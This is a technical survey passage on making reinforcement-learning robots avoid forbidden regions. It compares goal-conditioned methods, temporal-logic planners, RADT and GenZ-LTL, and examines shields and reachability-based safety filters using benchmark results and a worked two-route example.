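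An FB agent can't supply E, because F and B store averages. From the junction, the original plan uses 6.2 units of energy on average, but going on safely requires 9. A user therefore needs a separate map of the environment that lists every possible outcome and the most energy each action can use. Probabilities don't affect the threshold, which would still be 9 if the door were shut only one time in a million. That may be stricter than the user wants. If the map left out the possibility of a shut door, the threshold would drop to 5 and the robot could get stranded.

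Uncertainty about the robot's battery level is easier to handle than uncertainty about its position. If the battery sensor has a known maximum error, Ajdarów and colleagues suggest subtracting that error from the reading and rounding down. If the robot doesn't know exactly where it is, they keep a list of all the states it could be in and allow an action only if the battery is sufficient for all of them. The number of possible lists can grow exponentially with the number of states, so this is practical only for fairly small maps.

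## Agents that accept only a goal

The methods so far need an agent that can take a cost in some form, such as a penalised reward or a remaining budget, but a purely goal-conditioned policy takes only a target state. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger et al., 2025) describes such a goal as the intended outcome of a run. Staying out of X is a condition on everything that happens before the outcome, so the user cannot specify it through the goal.

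Either the user can keep the agent and choose its goals more cleverly, or, before pretraining starts, the designer can give the agent a second input that specifies regions to avoid.

### Combining goals with "and", "or" and "not"

*A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) gives a method for combining tasks an agent has learned into new ones. Each task is a set of places where the agent should finish. All tasks share the same deterministic environment and the same reward for each step along the way, and differ only in the reward for finishing in each place, which is either high or low.

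For each task, the agent learns an extended Q-function Q̄(s,g,a). This is the total reward for taking action a in state s and then heading for the finishing place g. Finishing anywhere other than g brings a very large penalty, so the agent learns a separate value for every g. An ordinary Q-function covers only the best finishing place, which is no help if a new task rules that place out. The agent can then combine tasks without further training:

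- A and B: min(Q̄_A, Q̄_B)
- A or B: max(Q̄_A, Q̄_B)
- not A: Q̄_all + Q̄_none − Q̄_A

Here Q̄_all is the value function for the task in which every place has the high reward, and Q̄_none is the value function for the task in which every place has the low reward. The agent takes the action with the highest combined value over all finishing places. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that this is optimal for the combined task.

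Adding "and not in X" to the command "finish at A" does not keep the robot out of X, because a robot that finishes at A has already not finished in X. For the finishing place A, Q̄_A equals Q̄_all. A has the low reward in task X, so Q̄_X equals Q̄_none there, and "not X" also gives Q̄_all. The minimum of the two is therefore Q̄_all. For every other finishing place, Q̄_A is already at its lowest possible value, Q̄_none, so taking the minimum doesn't change it. The combined Q-function is identical to Q̄_A, and the robot walks straight through X.

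In the four-room grid that Nangue Tasse and colleagues used, a run ends at a place only if the agent chooses a special "stay" action there. The agent is therefore penalized no more for crossing X than for crossing any other tile. If entering a place ended the run, the agent would have to go around X, but it would also have to go around every other possible finishing place, whatever the user had asked for.

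*A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) shows that in a deterministic environment, two functions, Q̄_all and Q̄_none, determine the optimal extended Q-function of every task. An agent can apply the logical operations to sets of goals and then look up each goal's value in one of these two functions, so it doesn't need to learn any other tasks. With random transitions this can fail, and the best combination may require a number of policies that grows exponentially with the number of goals.

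Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, state that the original algebra cannot handle avoidance. They add penalties during training for passing through regions. An ordinary step might carry a penalty of 0.1, a step in an undesired region C times that, and a step in one of the worst regions C² times that. If the robot's world were deterministic, the total penalty would be 0.3 + 0.1C for crossing X and 0.8 for the eight-step detour, so the robot would take the detour for any C above 5.

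Leahy and colleagues' method has two versions, and they prove both correct for deterministic environments only. The first makes the agent enter as few labelled regions as possible on the way to its target, and treats all those regions alike. The second lets the user name regions that are more important to avoid, and the agent will take a longer path or cross other regions to stay out of them. This second version requires the designer to train a separate "not X" task for each region X. Both versions require regions to be labelled before training, so a user can combine known regions in new ways but can't add a new one afterwards.

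### Planning a path of waypoints

A user can handle new regions by giving the agent a series of nearby goals instead of one distant goal:

1. Take some stored states as the nodes of a graph, and add the start and the goal.
2. Connect the nodes, and use the agent's own estimate of the distance between two nodes as the length of the edge.
3. Delete the nodes inside X and the edges that cross it.
4. Find the shortest remaining path, and give the agent each waypoint on it as a goal in turn.

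The distance comes from the value function. If the agent receives a reward of 1 on arrival and needs t steps, its value is γᵗ, so t = log V / log γ. For the robot's direct route, log 0.656 / log 0.9 gives 4 steps. An unreliable connection gets a longer estimated distance. If the agent arrives after 4 steps half the time and never arrives the other half, the formula gives 10.6 steps, so the planner will usually prefer a safer connection.

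Suppose the graph has a waypoint at each end of the stretch beside X. If the user deletes the direct edge from start to goal, the shortest remaining path is route B, which goes through the two waypoints. The planner has found the detour without any penalty weight. But the robot still slips into X one time in ten between the waypoints. Slipping in doesn't delay it, so the risk doesn't affect the estimated distance.

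Even if the agent doesn't slip, it chooses its own path between two waypoints, so a user who checks that the straight line between them avoids X can't be sure that the agent will. A walking robot can swing wide on a turn, and if a waypoint specifies only a position, the robot can arrive there at full speed, facing X.

Placing waypoints closer together limits how far the agent can stray. If it moves at most v per step and reaches the next waypoint within k steps, it is never more than kv/2 from the nearer waypoint. Any path between them is then safe as long as both waypoints are more than kv/2 from X. For a robot that moves 0.2 metres per step between waypoints five steps apart, the required clearance is 0.5 metres, so it can't use any corridor less than a metre wide between two forbidden regions. The guarantee also fails if the robot takes more than five steps, which a distance estimate can't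 rule out.

An FB agent has a better test for deciding which edges to delete, because it can estimate how much time its policy will spend in X on the way to a waypoint, subject to the errors in small costs described in an earlier section. A purely goal-conditioned agent can't estimate this, so its user would have to run it in a simulator or look through recorded runs.

### Instructions in temporal logic

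Some instructions specify an order of events, such as "stay out of X until you have reached A, then visit B". Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses these with operators for "eventually", "always" and "until". A program can translate any LTL instruction into a Büchi automaton, a diagram whose nodes record how much of the instruction the agent has completed. For an instruction with no end, such as patrolling between two zones, the agent succeeds if it keeps returning to one of the automaton's accepting nodes.

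Qiu, Mao and Zhu (2023), in *Instructing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Agents with Temporal Logic Objectives*, use this diagram as the graph for planning. Each edge leads from one goal to the next, and its length is −log V, where V is the agent's average value for getting from the first goal to the second. They learn this average alongside the policy. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest path to an accepting node and the shortest loop back to it, and the agent pursues the goals along this path in order. Its training includes no LTL instructions.

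One of their examples is a simulated four-legged robot in a building of 16 rooms. Its instruction allows eight sequences of rooms, and obstacles stand in the centres of some rooms. The planner can choose a sequence that is easy for the robot, because an obstacle in the way lowers the agent's value. But a forbidden region on a floor plan doesn't block the robot, so the agent's value for walking through it stays as high as before.

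The edge lengths also don't depend on which regions the agent must avoid. If two instructions have the same goals in the same order but forbid different regions, the planner uses the same edge lengths for both, and the policy receives the same goals.

In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) measured how often the method of Qiu and colleagues violates its instructions. In one environment, a robot had to keep visiting zones of certain colours and always stay out of others. The robot entered a forbidden zone in 37% of runs on one such instruction and 40% on another. These runs were ten times as long as those in training, which gave the robot many chances to enter a forbidden zone. Guo and colleagues attribute the violations to training the policy without an explicit safety constraint.

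### Putting the obstacle into the state

If planning around the agent isn't enough, the designer can teach the agent in advance about regions to avoid. The direct way is to add the region's position to the state, vary that position during training, and penalize the agent for entering the region.

AM-Lag does this by combining a goal-conditioned form of Q-learning, which discourages actions missing from the data, with a Lagrange multiplier on the cost. *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy* (Cao, Yan and colleagues, 2024) compares AM-Lag with the paper's own method, RbSL, which trains two policies. One imitates recorded runs that reached their goals, and the other, a recovery policy, steers away from the obstacle. A network estimates the cost of the next action, and the agent switches to the recovery policy when the estimate exceeds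 a limit.

The estimate is better suited to a forbidden region than an ordinary sum of costs is, because it counts only the first violation. A robot that enters X and stays for fifty steps has the same estimate as one that enters at the same moment and leaves immediately. The estimate is still discounted, however.

Cao and colleagues tested RbSL on simulated robot arms with an obstacle at a random position, and ran it on a real arm. When the data came only from expert runs, RbSL succeeded on 95% of attempts at a pick-and-place task, with an average cost of 0.87. The four other methods succeeded less often and had costs between 1.2 and 6.3.

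Both methods accept obstacles in new positions, but the designer has to retrain the agent if the size or number of obstacles changes. The state records only the centre of each obstacle, and the cost function used in training fixes the size, so a larger obstacle in the same place looks the same to the agent. Each additional obstacle lengthens the state, which changes the shape of the network's input.

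### Avoid regions in a prompt

Li and Zitnik (2025), in *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning*, remove these limits with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Like the constrained decision transformer, their agent, RADT, predicts the next action from the run so far, but its input starts with a prompt that describes the task. The prompt contains, in order:

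- a success flag, which is 1 if the run stays out of all the regions and 0 if it doesn't
- a marker that opens the list of regions
- one entry for each region, usually a box described by its lower and upper bounds
- a marker that announces the goal, then the goal itself
- a marker that ends the prompt

A transformer accepts lists of different lengths, so the user can add regions without changing the network. The bounds also give the size of each region.

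RADT learns from recordings of random movement, without rewards or costs. Li and Zitnik use hindsight relabelling, which treats a run's outcome as if it had been intended. They label the last state of each run as its goal, so every run becomes an example of how to reach a goal. They treat regions the same way, placing boxes of random sizes in the environment and setting the flag to show whether the run entered any of them. They then copy the run and redraw the boxes until the flag has the opposite value.

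Each run therefore appears twice in the training data, with the same movements but different boxes and opposite flags. The movements alone don't determine the flag, so the network has to learn how the movements relate to the boxes. In deployment, the user always sets the flag to 1.

Zhang and colleagues criticise ordinary goal relabelling because it discards the information a failed run provides about the original goal. RADT keeps failed runs and labels them with a flag, which turns out to be essential. In the arm task below, the full agent spends 4.9% of its time in the box, compared with 62.9% without the flag and 61.4% when trained only on successful runs without a flag. The figure is 46.4% when each region's entry omits its size, and 37.2% when training uses the boxes present during data recording instead of relabelled ones.

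Imitating success has two weaknesses, though. One is that some successful runs were lucky. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of runs along route B, which enters X one time in ten, and along a wider route that never does. Then 90% of the runs along B and all the runs along the wider route have a flag of 1. An agent that imitates the successful runs will therefore take route B 47% of the time and enter X on 4.7% of runs, even though it could always take the safe route.

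The other weakness comes from training the network with squared error, which makes it predict the average action. If half the successful runs pass a box on the left and half on the right, the average action leads straight into the box. RADT can reduce this problem because its input also includes its recent movements, so once it has veered to one side it can continue that way.

### RADT on a robot arm and in mazes

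Li and Zitnik compared RADT with AM-Lag and RbSL in a task where a simulated arm has to reach a point near a box. The arm could pass through the box, so an agent could reach the goal without avoiding the box at all. They trained RADT on boxes up to 0.16 wide and tested it on larger ones without further training, but they retrained the other two methods for every width. The table gives the average share of steps spent in the box, followed by the share of runs that reached the goal.

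| Box width | RADT | AM-Lag, retrained | RbSL, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 4.9%, 99% | 1.1%, 95% | 36.2%, 99% |
| 0.18 | 10.7%, 98% | 11.0%, 95% | 48.4%, 100% |
| 0.20 | 16.4%, 98% | 25.5%, 96% | 57.1%, 100% |
| 0.22 | 24.7%, 99% | 38.7%, 94% | 64.0%, 99% |
| 0.24 | 40.9%, 100% | 45.7%, 96% | 70.1%, 100% |

Within its training range, RADT spent more than four times as long in the box as AM-Lag. It did better than AM-Lag at the larger widths, despite not being retrained, but these baselines are weak. When the box was just 50% wider than those in training, RADT's time inside it rose from 4.9% to 40.9%, while it still reached the goal nearly 100% of the time. A user who watched only the success rate wouldn't notice that avoidance had broken down.

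Part of the increase comes from the task itself, since AM-Lag also got much worse with retraining. An agent that did not explicitly account for the box spent 46.2% of its time inside it at the smallest width and 72.9% at the largest. RADT therefore still avoided the largest box to some extent.

Adding expert runs to the training data reduced the time RADT spent in the larger boxes, but with 30% expert data its success rate at the largest width fell to 79%. Li and Zitnik suggest that the experts stayed far from obstacles, and that such detours take too long when the box is large.

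In a U-shaped maze, a simulated point-sized agent had to avoid randomly placed circles. For tests with more than three circles, Li and Zitnik trained RADT with at most three, but again retrained the other methods each time.

| Circles | RADT | AM-Lag, retrained | RbSL, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5%, 93% | 2.5%, 89% | 2.3%, 81% |
| 3 | 4.5%, 87% | 4.5%, 65% | 5.9%, 18% |
| 5 | 8.8%, 85% | 10.1%, 76% | 9.6%, 5% |
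| 7 | 12.7%, 83% | 12.7%, 78% | 24.2%, 0% |
| 10 | 16.3%, 92% | 16.2%, 82% | – |
| 20 | 29.3%, 91% | 24.4%, 79% | – |

RADT handles extra regions better than larger ones. With up to ten circles, it spends about as little time inside them as AM-Lag does and reaches the goal more often. RbSL's results are too erratic to conclude much from. Its success rate was 5% with five circles but 77% with four and 76% with six, so the drop seems to come from failed training runs rather than a harder maze.

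In two mazes with more dead ends, RADT reached the goal more often than AM-Lag at every number of circles, and in most settings it spent a similar or smaller share of its time inside the circles. In an open area with two to four rectangles of varying size and shape, RADT spent the smallest share of its time inside the rectangles, 2.1% against 3.8% for AM-Lag. All the methods had trained on the same range of rectangles for this test.

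The share of time spent in a region is a lenient measure, because an agent can lower it by spending more time outside. Five steps in X are half of a ten-step run but a tenth of a fifty-step run. Li and Zitnik chose this measure because an agent can keep its total cost low by rushing straight through the region. They also chose which version of each trained network to keep by measuring these same scores in the environment, so the results for all the methods are probably somewhat inflated.

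In a stricter test, any entry into a forbidden region ended the run and counted as a failure. In the U-shaped maze, RADT failed on 10% of runs with one circle, 34% with three, 56% with five and 59% with seven. AM-Lag did slightly better with five and seven circles, failing on 51% and 56% of runs. Some of these failures may have been unavoidable, since overlapping circles can block a corridor. Still, an average of 8.8% of the time in forbidden regions corresponds to failure on more than half of all runs, and the failure rate is what matters to someone who needs to keep an agent out of a stairwell.

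Li and Zitnik also applied RADT to a simulation of gene activity in mouse heart development. The state records which of 15 genes are active, and each action flips one of them. The task is to reach a particular cell type while avoiding an intermediate state, because some intermediate states could carry a risk of tumours. From one starting point, every run passed through a certain state until the user listed it as forbidden, after which every run took a longer path around it. From a second, random transitions made it impossible to guarantee avoiding the forbidden state, but the agent visited it less often. In the third case, the forbidden state was the starting state, and the agent left it after three steps instead of five.

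That last response is sensible for a cell, but the agent never reported that the constraint was impossible to meet. RADT has no limit b and no penalty weight λ, so a user can't specify whether it should then give up the goal or violate the constraint.

### Training on the worst moment of a run

Averages over time and over runs can hide a single violation, so reach-avoid training instead scores a run by its worst moment. *Vision-Language Guided Safe Dynamic Manipulation via Object-Centric Transformers* (Saxena, Kroemer and Bajcsy, 2025) uses one function that is non-negative when the robot has completed its task and another that is negative whenever it breaks a constraint. A run gets a good score only if it completes the task at some moment without having broken a constraint before then, so later progress can't make up for a violation.

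Saxena and colleagues' robot arm has to pull a box out from under a stack on a cluttered table. Like RADT, the policy is a transformer whose input is a list, here with one entry per object. Each entry includes the constraint for that object, for example that the arm may push it but not hit it hard. At test time, a vision-language model fills in these constraints from a photograph, choosing from a fixed set. The researchers report that the policy handled new combinations of constraints and more clutter than in training. The policy can't handle a type of constraint that was missing from the set.

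GenZ-LTL, by Guo and colleagues, applies a similar idea to LTL instructions. It also starts from the Büchi automaton, but each step of the plan pairs one label to reach with a set of labels to avoid. The policy takes both as input. Guo and colleagues train the agent on one randomly drawn pair at a time, never on a complete instruction.

The constraint uses a function h, which is positive in forbidden states and zero or negative elsewhere. The agent has to keep

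V_h(s) = the maximum of h over all future states

at or below zero wherever this is possible. Where it isn't, the agent tries to make V_h as small as it can. Entering X at step 26 is now as bad as entering at step 2, which fixes the problem with discounted costs. The training algorithm enforces the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier λ(s) that depends on the state, so the agent can be strict next to a forbidden zone and relaxed elsewhere.

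Random slips are harder to treat this way, because the maximum then varies from run to run and a network fitted to many runs will learn roughly the average. If h is 1 in X and −1 elsewhere, route B averages −0.8, so it would meet the constraint despite entering X one time in ten. Setting h to 0 outside X gives an average of 0.1 and correctly rejects the route, but then even a slight overestimate rules out a safe route.

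Guo and colleagues also simplify the agent's observations. Their robot measures the distance to zones of each colour in many directions. For each pair, they keep the readings for the target colour and merge the readings for all forbidden colours by taking the shortest distance in each direction. The policy then receives only one set of readings for "reach" and one for "avoid", so two forbidden colours are no harder to represent than one. In principle, a user could use a map to calculate the distances to a new forbidden region and add them to the merged readings.

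If a GenZ-LTL agent hasn't reached a label after a certain time, it switches to another one that the instruction allows. For example, it might have to reach either a magenta zone or a place that is both blue and green. When no blue and green zones overlapped, agents using earlier methods got stuck trying to reach such a place, while the GenZ-LTL agent could go to the magenta zone instead.

The tests used a grid of letters and the coloured zones, with five training runs per method and 100 test runs for each. The table gives the average success rate and the average share of runs that broke the instruction. DeepLTL and RAD-embeddings are earlier methods that give the policy a summary of the whole remaining task.

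| | Letters, simpler | Letters, harder | Zones, simpler | Zones, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL | 98%, 0% | 95%, 0% | 99%, 1% | 98%, 1% |
| DeepLTL | 87%, 0% | 76%, 1% | 91%, 4% | 87%, 3% |
| RAD-embeddings | 90%, 4% | 82%, 7% | 94%, 4% | 70%, 0% |
| Qiu and colleagues | 87%, 3% | 65%, 11% | 88%, 5% | 70%, 9% |

GenZ-LTL was also faster than DeepLTL on the harder zone instructions, taking 409 steps against 505, so its low violation rate didn't come from moving more slowly. Its advantage in avoiding violations grew on the patrolling tasks, where it entered forbidden coloured zones in 3% to 7% of runs, compared with 13% to 39% for DeepLTL.

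The simplified readings explain some of this advantage, but the constraint also helps on its own. Guo and colleagues removed the simplification in a test where a forbidden zone always lay between the robot and its target. The agent was still safer than DeepLTL, though not as good as the full version.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that working on one pair at a time has a drawback. The agent may reach its first target at a spot from which it can't get to the second without crossing a forbidden zone. A planner that looked further ahead could choose a different spot.

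### Outside the training range

Training makes RADT, AM-Lag, RbSL and GenZ-LTL likely to avoid regions like those they trained on, but nothing bounds how often they will enter a region that is larger, differently shaped or more closely surrounded by others. Even within the training range, their measured violation rates are not guarantees. GenZ-LTL's state-wise constraint is a training objective, which the trained network may fail to meet.

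The measurements show no clear point at which learned avoidance fails. RADT kept up with a retrained agent on more than three times as many circles as it had trained on, but a box one eighth wider than those in training doubled the time it spent inside. All the methods that Guo and colleagues tested, including GenZ-LTL, got worse as the zones grew larger or more numerous. A longer run also leaves more time for a mistake. If GenZ-LTL's 7% on the hardest patrolling task built up evenly, it would amount to about 0.7% for a run as long as those in training.

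A user can try to compensate by drawing the region larger than it is. Li and Zitnik did this in the mazes by describing each circle as the square around it. When they gave the agent the exact circles, it reached the goal more often but spent slightly more time inside the circles. Padding works only while the padded region stays within the training range. Adding a margin of 0.04 to each side of a box 0.16 wide makes it 0.24 wide, and RADT spent 40.9% of its time inside a box of that size.

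## Shields that override unsafe actions

A shield, or safety filter, checks each action the agent proposes before it reaches the motors and replaces any that could lead to a violation. The check doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, so a user can attach a shield to any frozen agent, including one that accepts only a goal. The energy-safe actions described earlier amount to a shield for batteries.

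### From a forbidden region to a safe set

A shield starts from a forbidden set, here the region X. Blocking only the actions that lead straight into X is not enough if the robot has momentum. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a fast car so close to an obstacle that braking can no longer prevent a crash.

The shield therefore needs a safe invariant set Ω, a set of states outside X from which some action always keeps the robot in Ω. Suppose the robot is heading straight for X, covers v tiles per step, and can change v by at most one per step. At speed 3, braking as hard as possible moves it 2 more tiles, then 1, then 0, so it needs at least 3 free tiles in front of it. With only 2, it is still outside X but certain to enter.

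Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a classical way to find Ω. Let K₀ contain every state outside X, and repeat:

Kₖ₊₁ = the states in Kₖ from which some action is certain to lead to a state in Kₖ.

Kₖ then contains the states from which the robot can stay out of X for at least k more steps. As k grows, the number of free tiles a robot at speed 4 needs rises from 0 to 3, then 5, and finally 6. Stopping the iteration early is dangerous, because after one round a robot at speed 4 with only 3 free tiles still counts as safe. Wang and Zhang prove that these sets shrink to the largest possible Ω if the transitions are continuous and the sets of states and actions meet some technical conditions.

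An action is allowed in a state if all its possible next states lie in Ω. If the robot has 5 free tiles at speed 3, keeping its speed would leave it with 2, one too few, so it has to brake. With 6 free tiles, it can keep its speed.

When the shield blocks an action, it needs a replacement. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lists three choices: a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the allowed action with the highest Q-value. The replacement also has to be safe for the robot. A humanoid that freezes its joints in mid-stride will fall over, so it needs a controlled sequence of movements to stop.

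Pranger and Könighofer also describe a pre-shield, which gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. An FB agent with a few discrete actions can use such a list because it scores each action by F(s,a,z)ᵀz. A controller that outputs joint commands directly needs a post-shield, which corrects the command afterwards.

### Shields computed from a model

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). They start from a rule in temporal logic and a simplified, finite model of the environment, and treat the environment as an opponent. The shield allows an action only if the agent can keep obeying the rule whatever the environment does next.

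This is too strict for many environments with random events. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compute probabilities instead. In the version by Pranger and Könighofer, the risk of an action is

risk(s,a) = the sum over s′ of P(s′|s,a) × p(s′),

where p(s′) is the lowest probability of entering X that any policy can achieve from s′. The shield allows the action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. If every action exceeds δ, it allows the least risky ones.

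In the two-route example, only two moves carry any risk:

| Proposed action | Risk | Shield with δ = 0 | Shield with δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A: step from the edge into X | 1 | Blocks | Blocks |
| Route B: cross the slippery spot | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 | Blocks | Allows |
| Stand still outside X | 0 | Allows | Allows |

The zero-risk shield blocks both routes, so the robot can't reach its goal. The 10% shield allows route B. Neither shield blocks the first step of route A, because the robot can still stop after taking it.

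The threshold δ applies to each action, not to the whole run. If route B had two slippery spots, the risk at each would still be 0.1, since the robot could stand still after crossing the first. The shield would allow both crossings, and the probability of entering X would be 0.19, or 0.65 with ten slippery spots. The shield guarantees the threshold for a whole run only if δ is zero, although Pranger and Könighofer write that it provably enforces the threshold. Over H steps, the risk can reach as much as Hδ. A threshold of 0.0125 would keep the risk of an eight-step run within 10%, but it would also block route B, because all of that route's risk comes in one step.

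Pranger and Könighofer tested their shields in MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds. In one environment, the agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava, with a 10% chance of slipping. Agents trained with shield thresholds of 0.01 or 0.001 soon earned high rewards and had few accidents. An agent without a shield also learned to reach the goal fairly well, but it fell into the lava throughout training. In a second environment, an opponent tried to catch the agent. With a zero-risk shield designed for the opponent's worst-case moves, the agent learned to reach the goal while avoiding capture. Without the shield, it never learned to escape reliably.

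Jansen and colleagues had earlier tested their shields on Pac-Man and on simulated service robots, and found that shielded agents needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes to learn. In all of these tests, the agent learned with the shield in place. Pranger and Könighofer's tool also lists every state of the model, so it works only for small models.

A shield can also change the probabilities of actions instead of blocking them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) multiplies the probability of each action by the estimated probability that it is safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This suits noisy sensors, because the shield doesn't have to make a yes-or-no decision on uncertain evidence. But it would have no effect on an ordinary FB policy, which gives one action a probability of 1, because rescaling would return that probability to 1.

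### Filters from reachability analysis

Engineers usually work with continuous positions and speeds, and they often compute the safe set by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis. They choose a margin ℓ(s) that is negative inside the forbidden set and zero or positive outside it, such as the distance to X. The safety value of a state is the smallest margin the robot will have from then on if it does its best to stay safe:

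V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′)},

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. V is negative exactly where a violation has become unavoidable. For the braking robot, V is the number of free tiles minus the stopping distance. At speed 3 with 5 free tiles, V = 5 − 3 = 2. The same calculation gives a fallback policy, which always takes the action with the highest V.

The exact calculation needs a grid over all the state variables. Wang and Zhang used 331,240 grid points for a simple car with three state variables (two for position and one for heading). With 12 variables and 40 points for each, the grid would need about 10¹⁹ points. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at six continuous variables.

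Oh and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate V and a second network to act as the fallback policy. They compare two ways of using them. A value-based filter lets the agent act while the estimate of V is high enough. A rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and lets the agent act only if the simulated robot comes to a stop without a violation.

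The rollout-based filter is safer because it checks a complete escape route before each action. If the learned fallback policy is poor, the check fails more often and the filter intervenes too much, but it doesn't approve an unsafe action. This holds as long as the simulation is accurate and a stopped robot stays safe.

Random disturbances are harder to handle. Reachability analysis usually assumes the worst disturbance within some range at every step, so, like the zero-risk shield, it can rule out almost everything. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz et al., 2026) gives an example with a one-dimensional system whose disturbance follows a bell curve cut off at four standard deviations. If the disturbance always takes its worst value, the system can never reach its target from outside, even though it has a high probability of success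 from many states when the disturbance is random.

### When a filter doesn't reduce the reward

Oh and colleagues prove that a filter need not reduce the agent's reward any more than the safety constraint itself does. Their theorem requires a perfect filter φ, meaning that φ(s,a) is always an allowed action and equals a whenever a is already allowed. The allowed actions have to come from the largest possible Ω. The theorem also assumes that every run starts in Ω, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time.

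Under these assumptions, the agent never leaves Ω during training, and learning algorithms that normally converge still do so with the filter in place. If the agent's policy is within ε of optimal in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together are within ε of the best policy that never violates the constraint.

The proof compares two equations. In the filtered environment, the best achievable value satisfies

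V(s) = max over all a of [r(s,φ(s,a)) + γE[V(s′)]],

where s′ follows from the filtered action. For safe policies in the original environment, it satisfies

V(s) = max over allowed a of [r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]].

As a ranges over all actions, φ(s,a) ranges over exactly the allowed ones, so the two equations are the same. With a discount below 1, they have only one solution. If a filter also blocked some safe actions, the agent would be optimal only among policies that also avoid those actions.

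Oh and colleagues tested this in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. A small wheeled robot had to reach a goal among four pillars, or drive quickly around a circle inside a walled square. With the rollout-based filter, the robot had no violations in either task during training, over five runs of 100,000 steps for the first task and 150,000 for the second. With the value-based filter, it had some violations, but fewer than with either of two standard training methods that used no filter. Agents that trained with a filter earned at least as much reward as those that trained without one.

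The result for the rollout-based filter depends on an accurate simulation of the robot. A filter for a physical robot would need a safety margin to cover errors in its model.

### Why a frozen agent stalls

The theorem applies to agents that are close to optimal with the filter in place, but a frozen agent learned to act without one. If its only task is to reach the goal, it heads for route A.

Suppose the user adds the 10% shield. The robot takes one step to the edge of X and selects another step forward, but the shield makes it stand still instead. The state hasn't changed, so a deterministic policy selects the same step again, and the robot stays there forever. If the replacement action is a step back, the robot ends up in a loop like the one FB-safe can cause. In both cases, the robot avoids X but never takes route B, even though the shield would allow it.

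The theorem still holds for this robot but says nothing useful. The best policy the 10% shield allows is route B, with a value of 0.430, while the stalled robot earns 0. The frozen policy is therefore within 0.430 of the optimum in the filtered environment, and the theorem guarantees a reward of at least 0.430 − 0.430 = 0. (Oh and colleagues require zero risk, but their comparison of the two equations works for any fixed set of allowed actions.)

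Letting the agent pick the allowed action with the highest Q-value doesn't help here. At the edge of X, the robot is three steps from the goal by the direct route. Its Q-values are computed as if it could take this route on the next step, so standing still for a step has a value of 0.9⁴ = 0.656, while stepping back has a value of 0.9⁵ = 0.590. The robot therefore stands still.

Oh and colleagues mention earlier reports of policies that keep triggering a filter in this way, which they call chattering. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, measured how often chattering prevents an agent from finishing its task. A simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red blocks without knocking the red ones over. They tested two learned filters separately on the same frozen policy. One intervenes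 when its estimate of the discounted risk of a violation exceeds a threshold, and the other uses reachability analysis. They ran each version 50 times.

| | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Didn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk filter, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk filter, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Reachability filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

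Halving the threshold of the risk filter prevented only three more accidents but left 33 more runs unfinished. The reachability filter caused no stalling, so a filter doesn't always stop a frozen policy from finishing. In this task, the arm could be gentler with the red blocks and still reach the green one, whereas a robot on route A has to give up its whole plan.

### Getting the shielded robot to its goal

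One solution is to combine the shield with a penalty. If the agent follows z_R − λz_C with λ between 0.303 and 6.56, it chooses route B, and the shield only has to override its mistakes. The shield also makes a low λ less dangerous, because the robot stalls outside X instead of walking through it.

The user can take each override as a sign that λ is too low. From the edge of X, going forward has a value of 0.729 and a cost of 0.9. Turning back and taking route B takes nine steps, with a value of 0.387 and an expected cost of 0.059. The agent therefore turns back once λ exceeds

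(0.729 − 0.387)/(0.9 − 0.059) = 0.41.

If λ starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 after every override, the robot turns back after the fifth override. The user then has to keep λ at its new level, because the robot would head for X again if λ were below 0.303 when it got back to its starting point.

This works only if the agent can represent X well enough to prefer route B. An agent with the coarse zones from an earlier example can't do that. If an agent accepts only goals, a planner can choose waypoints around X, and the shield can stop the robot from cutting through X between them.

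A filter can also change the agent's goals instead of its actions. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) does this for a four-legged robot. The robot's frozen policy takes a target position for each foot and computes how to move the joints. The filter simulates the next five footsteps. If it predicts a collision, it simulates hundreds of variations of the foot targets and chooses new ones that avoid obstacles and stay close to the original plan. This search runs about three times per second, while the policy continues to control the joints 50 times per second.

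In simulation, this approach led to fewer collisions and smaller changes to the plan than two filters that used a simplified model of the robot. It didn't eliminate collisions. The filter penalizes them heavily rather than imposing a strict constraint, and the robot sometimes misses its targets. Shirwatkar and colleagues also assume the filter has an exact map of the obstacles.

A user could search over an FB agent's task vectors in the same way, by simulating π_z for several values of z and choosing one that reaches the goal without entering X. This requires a simulator but doesn't rely on the agent's estimates of cost.

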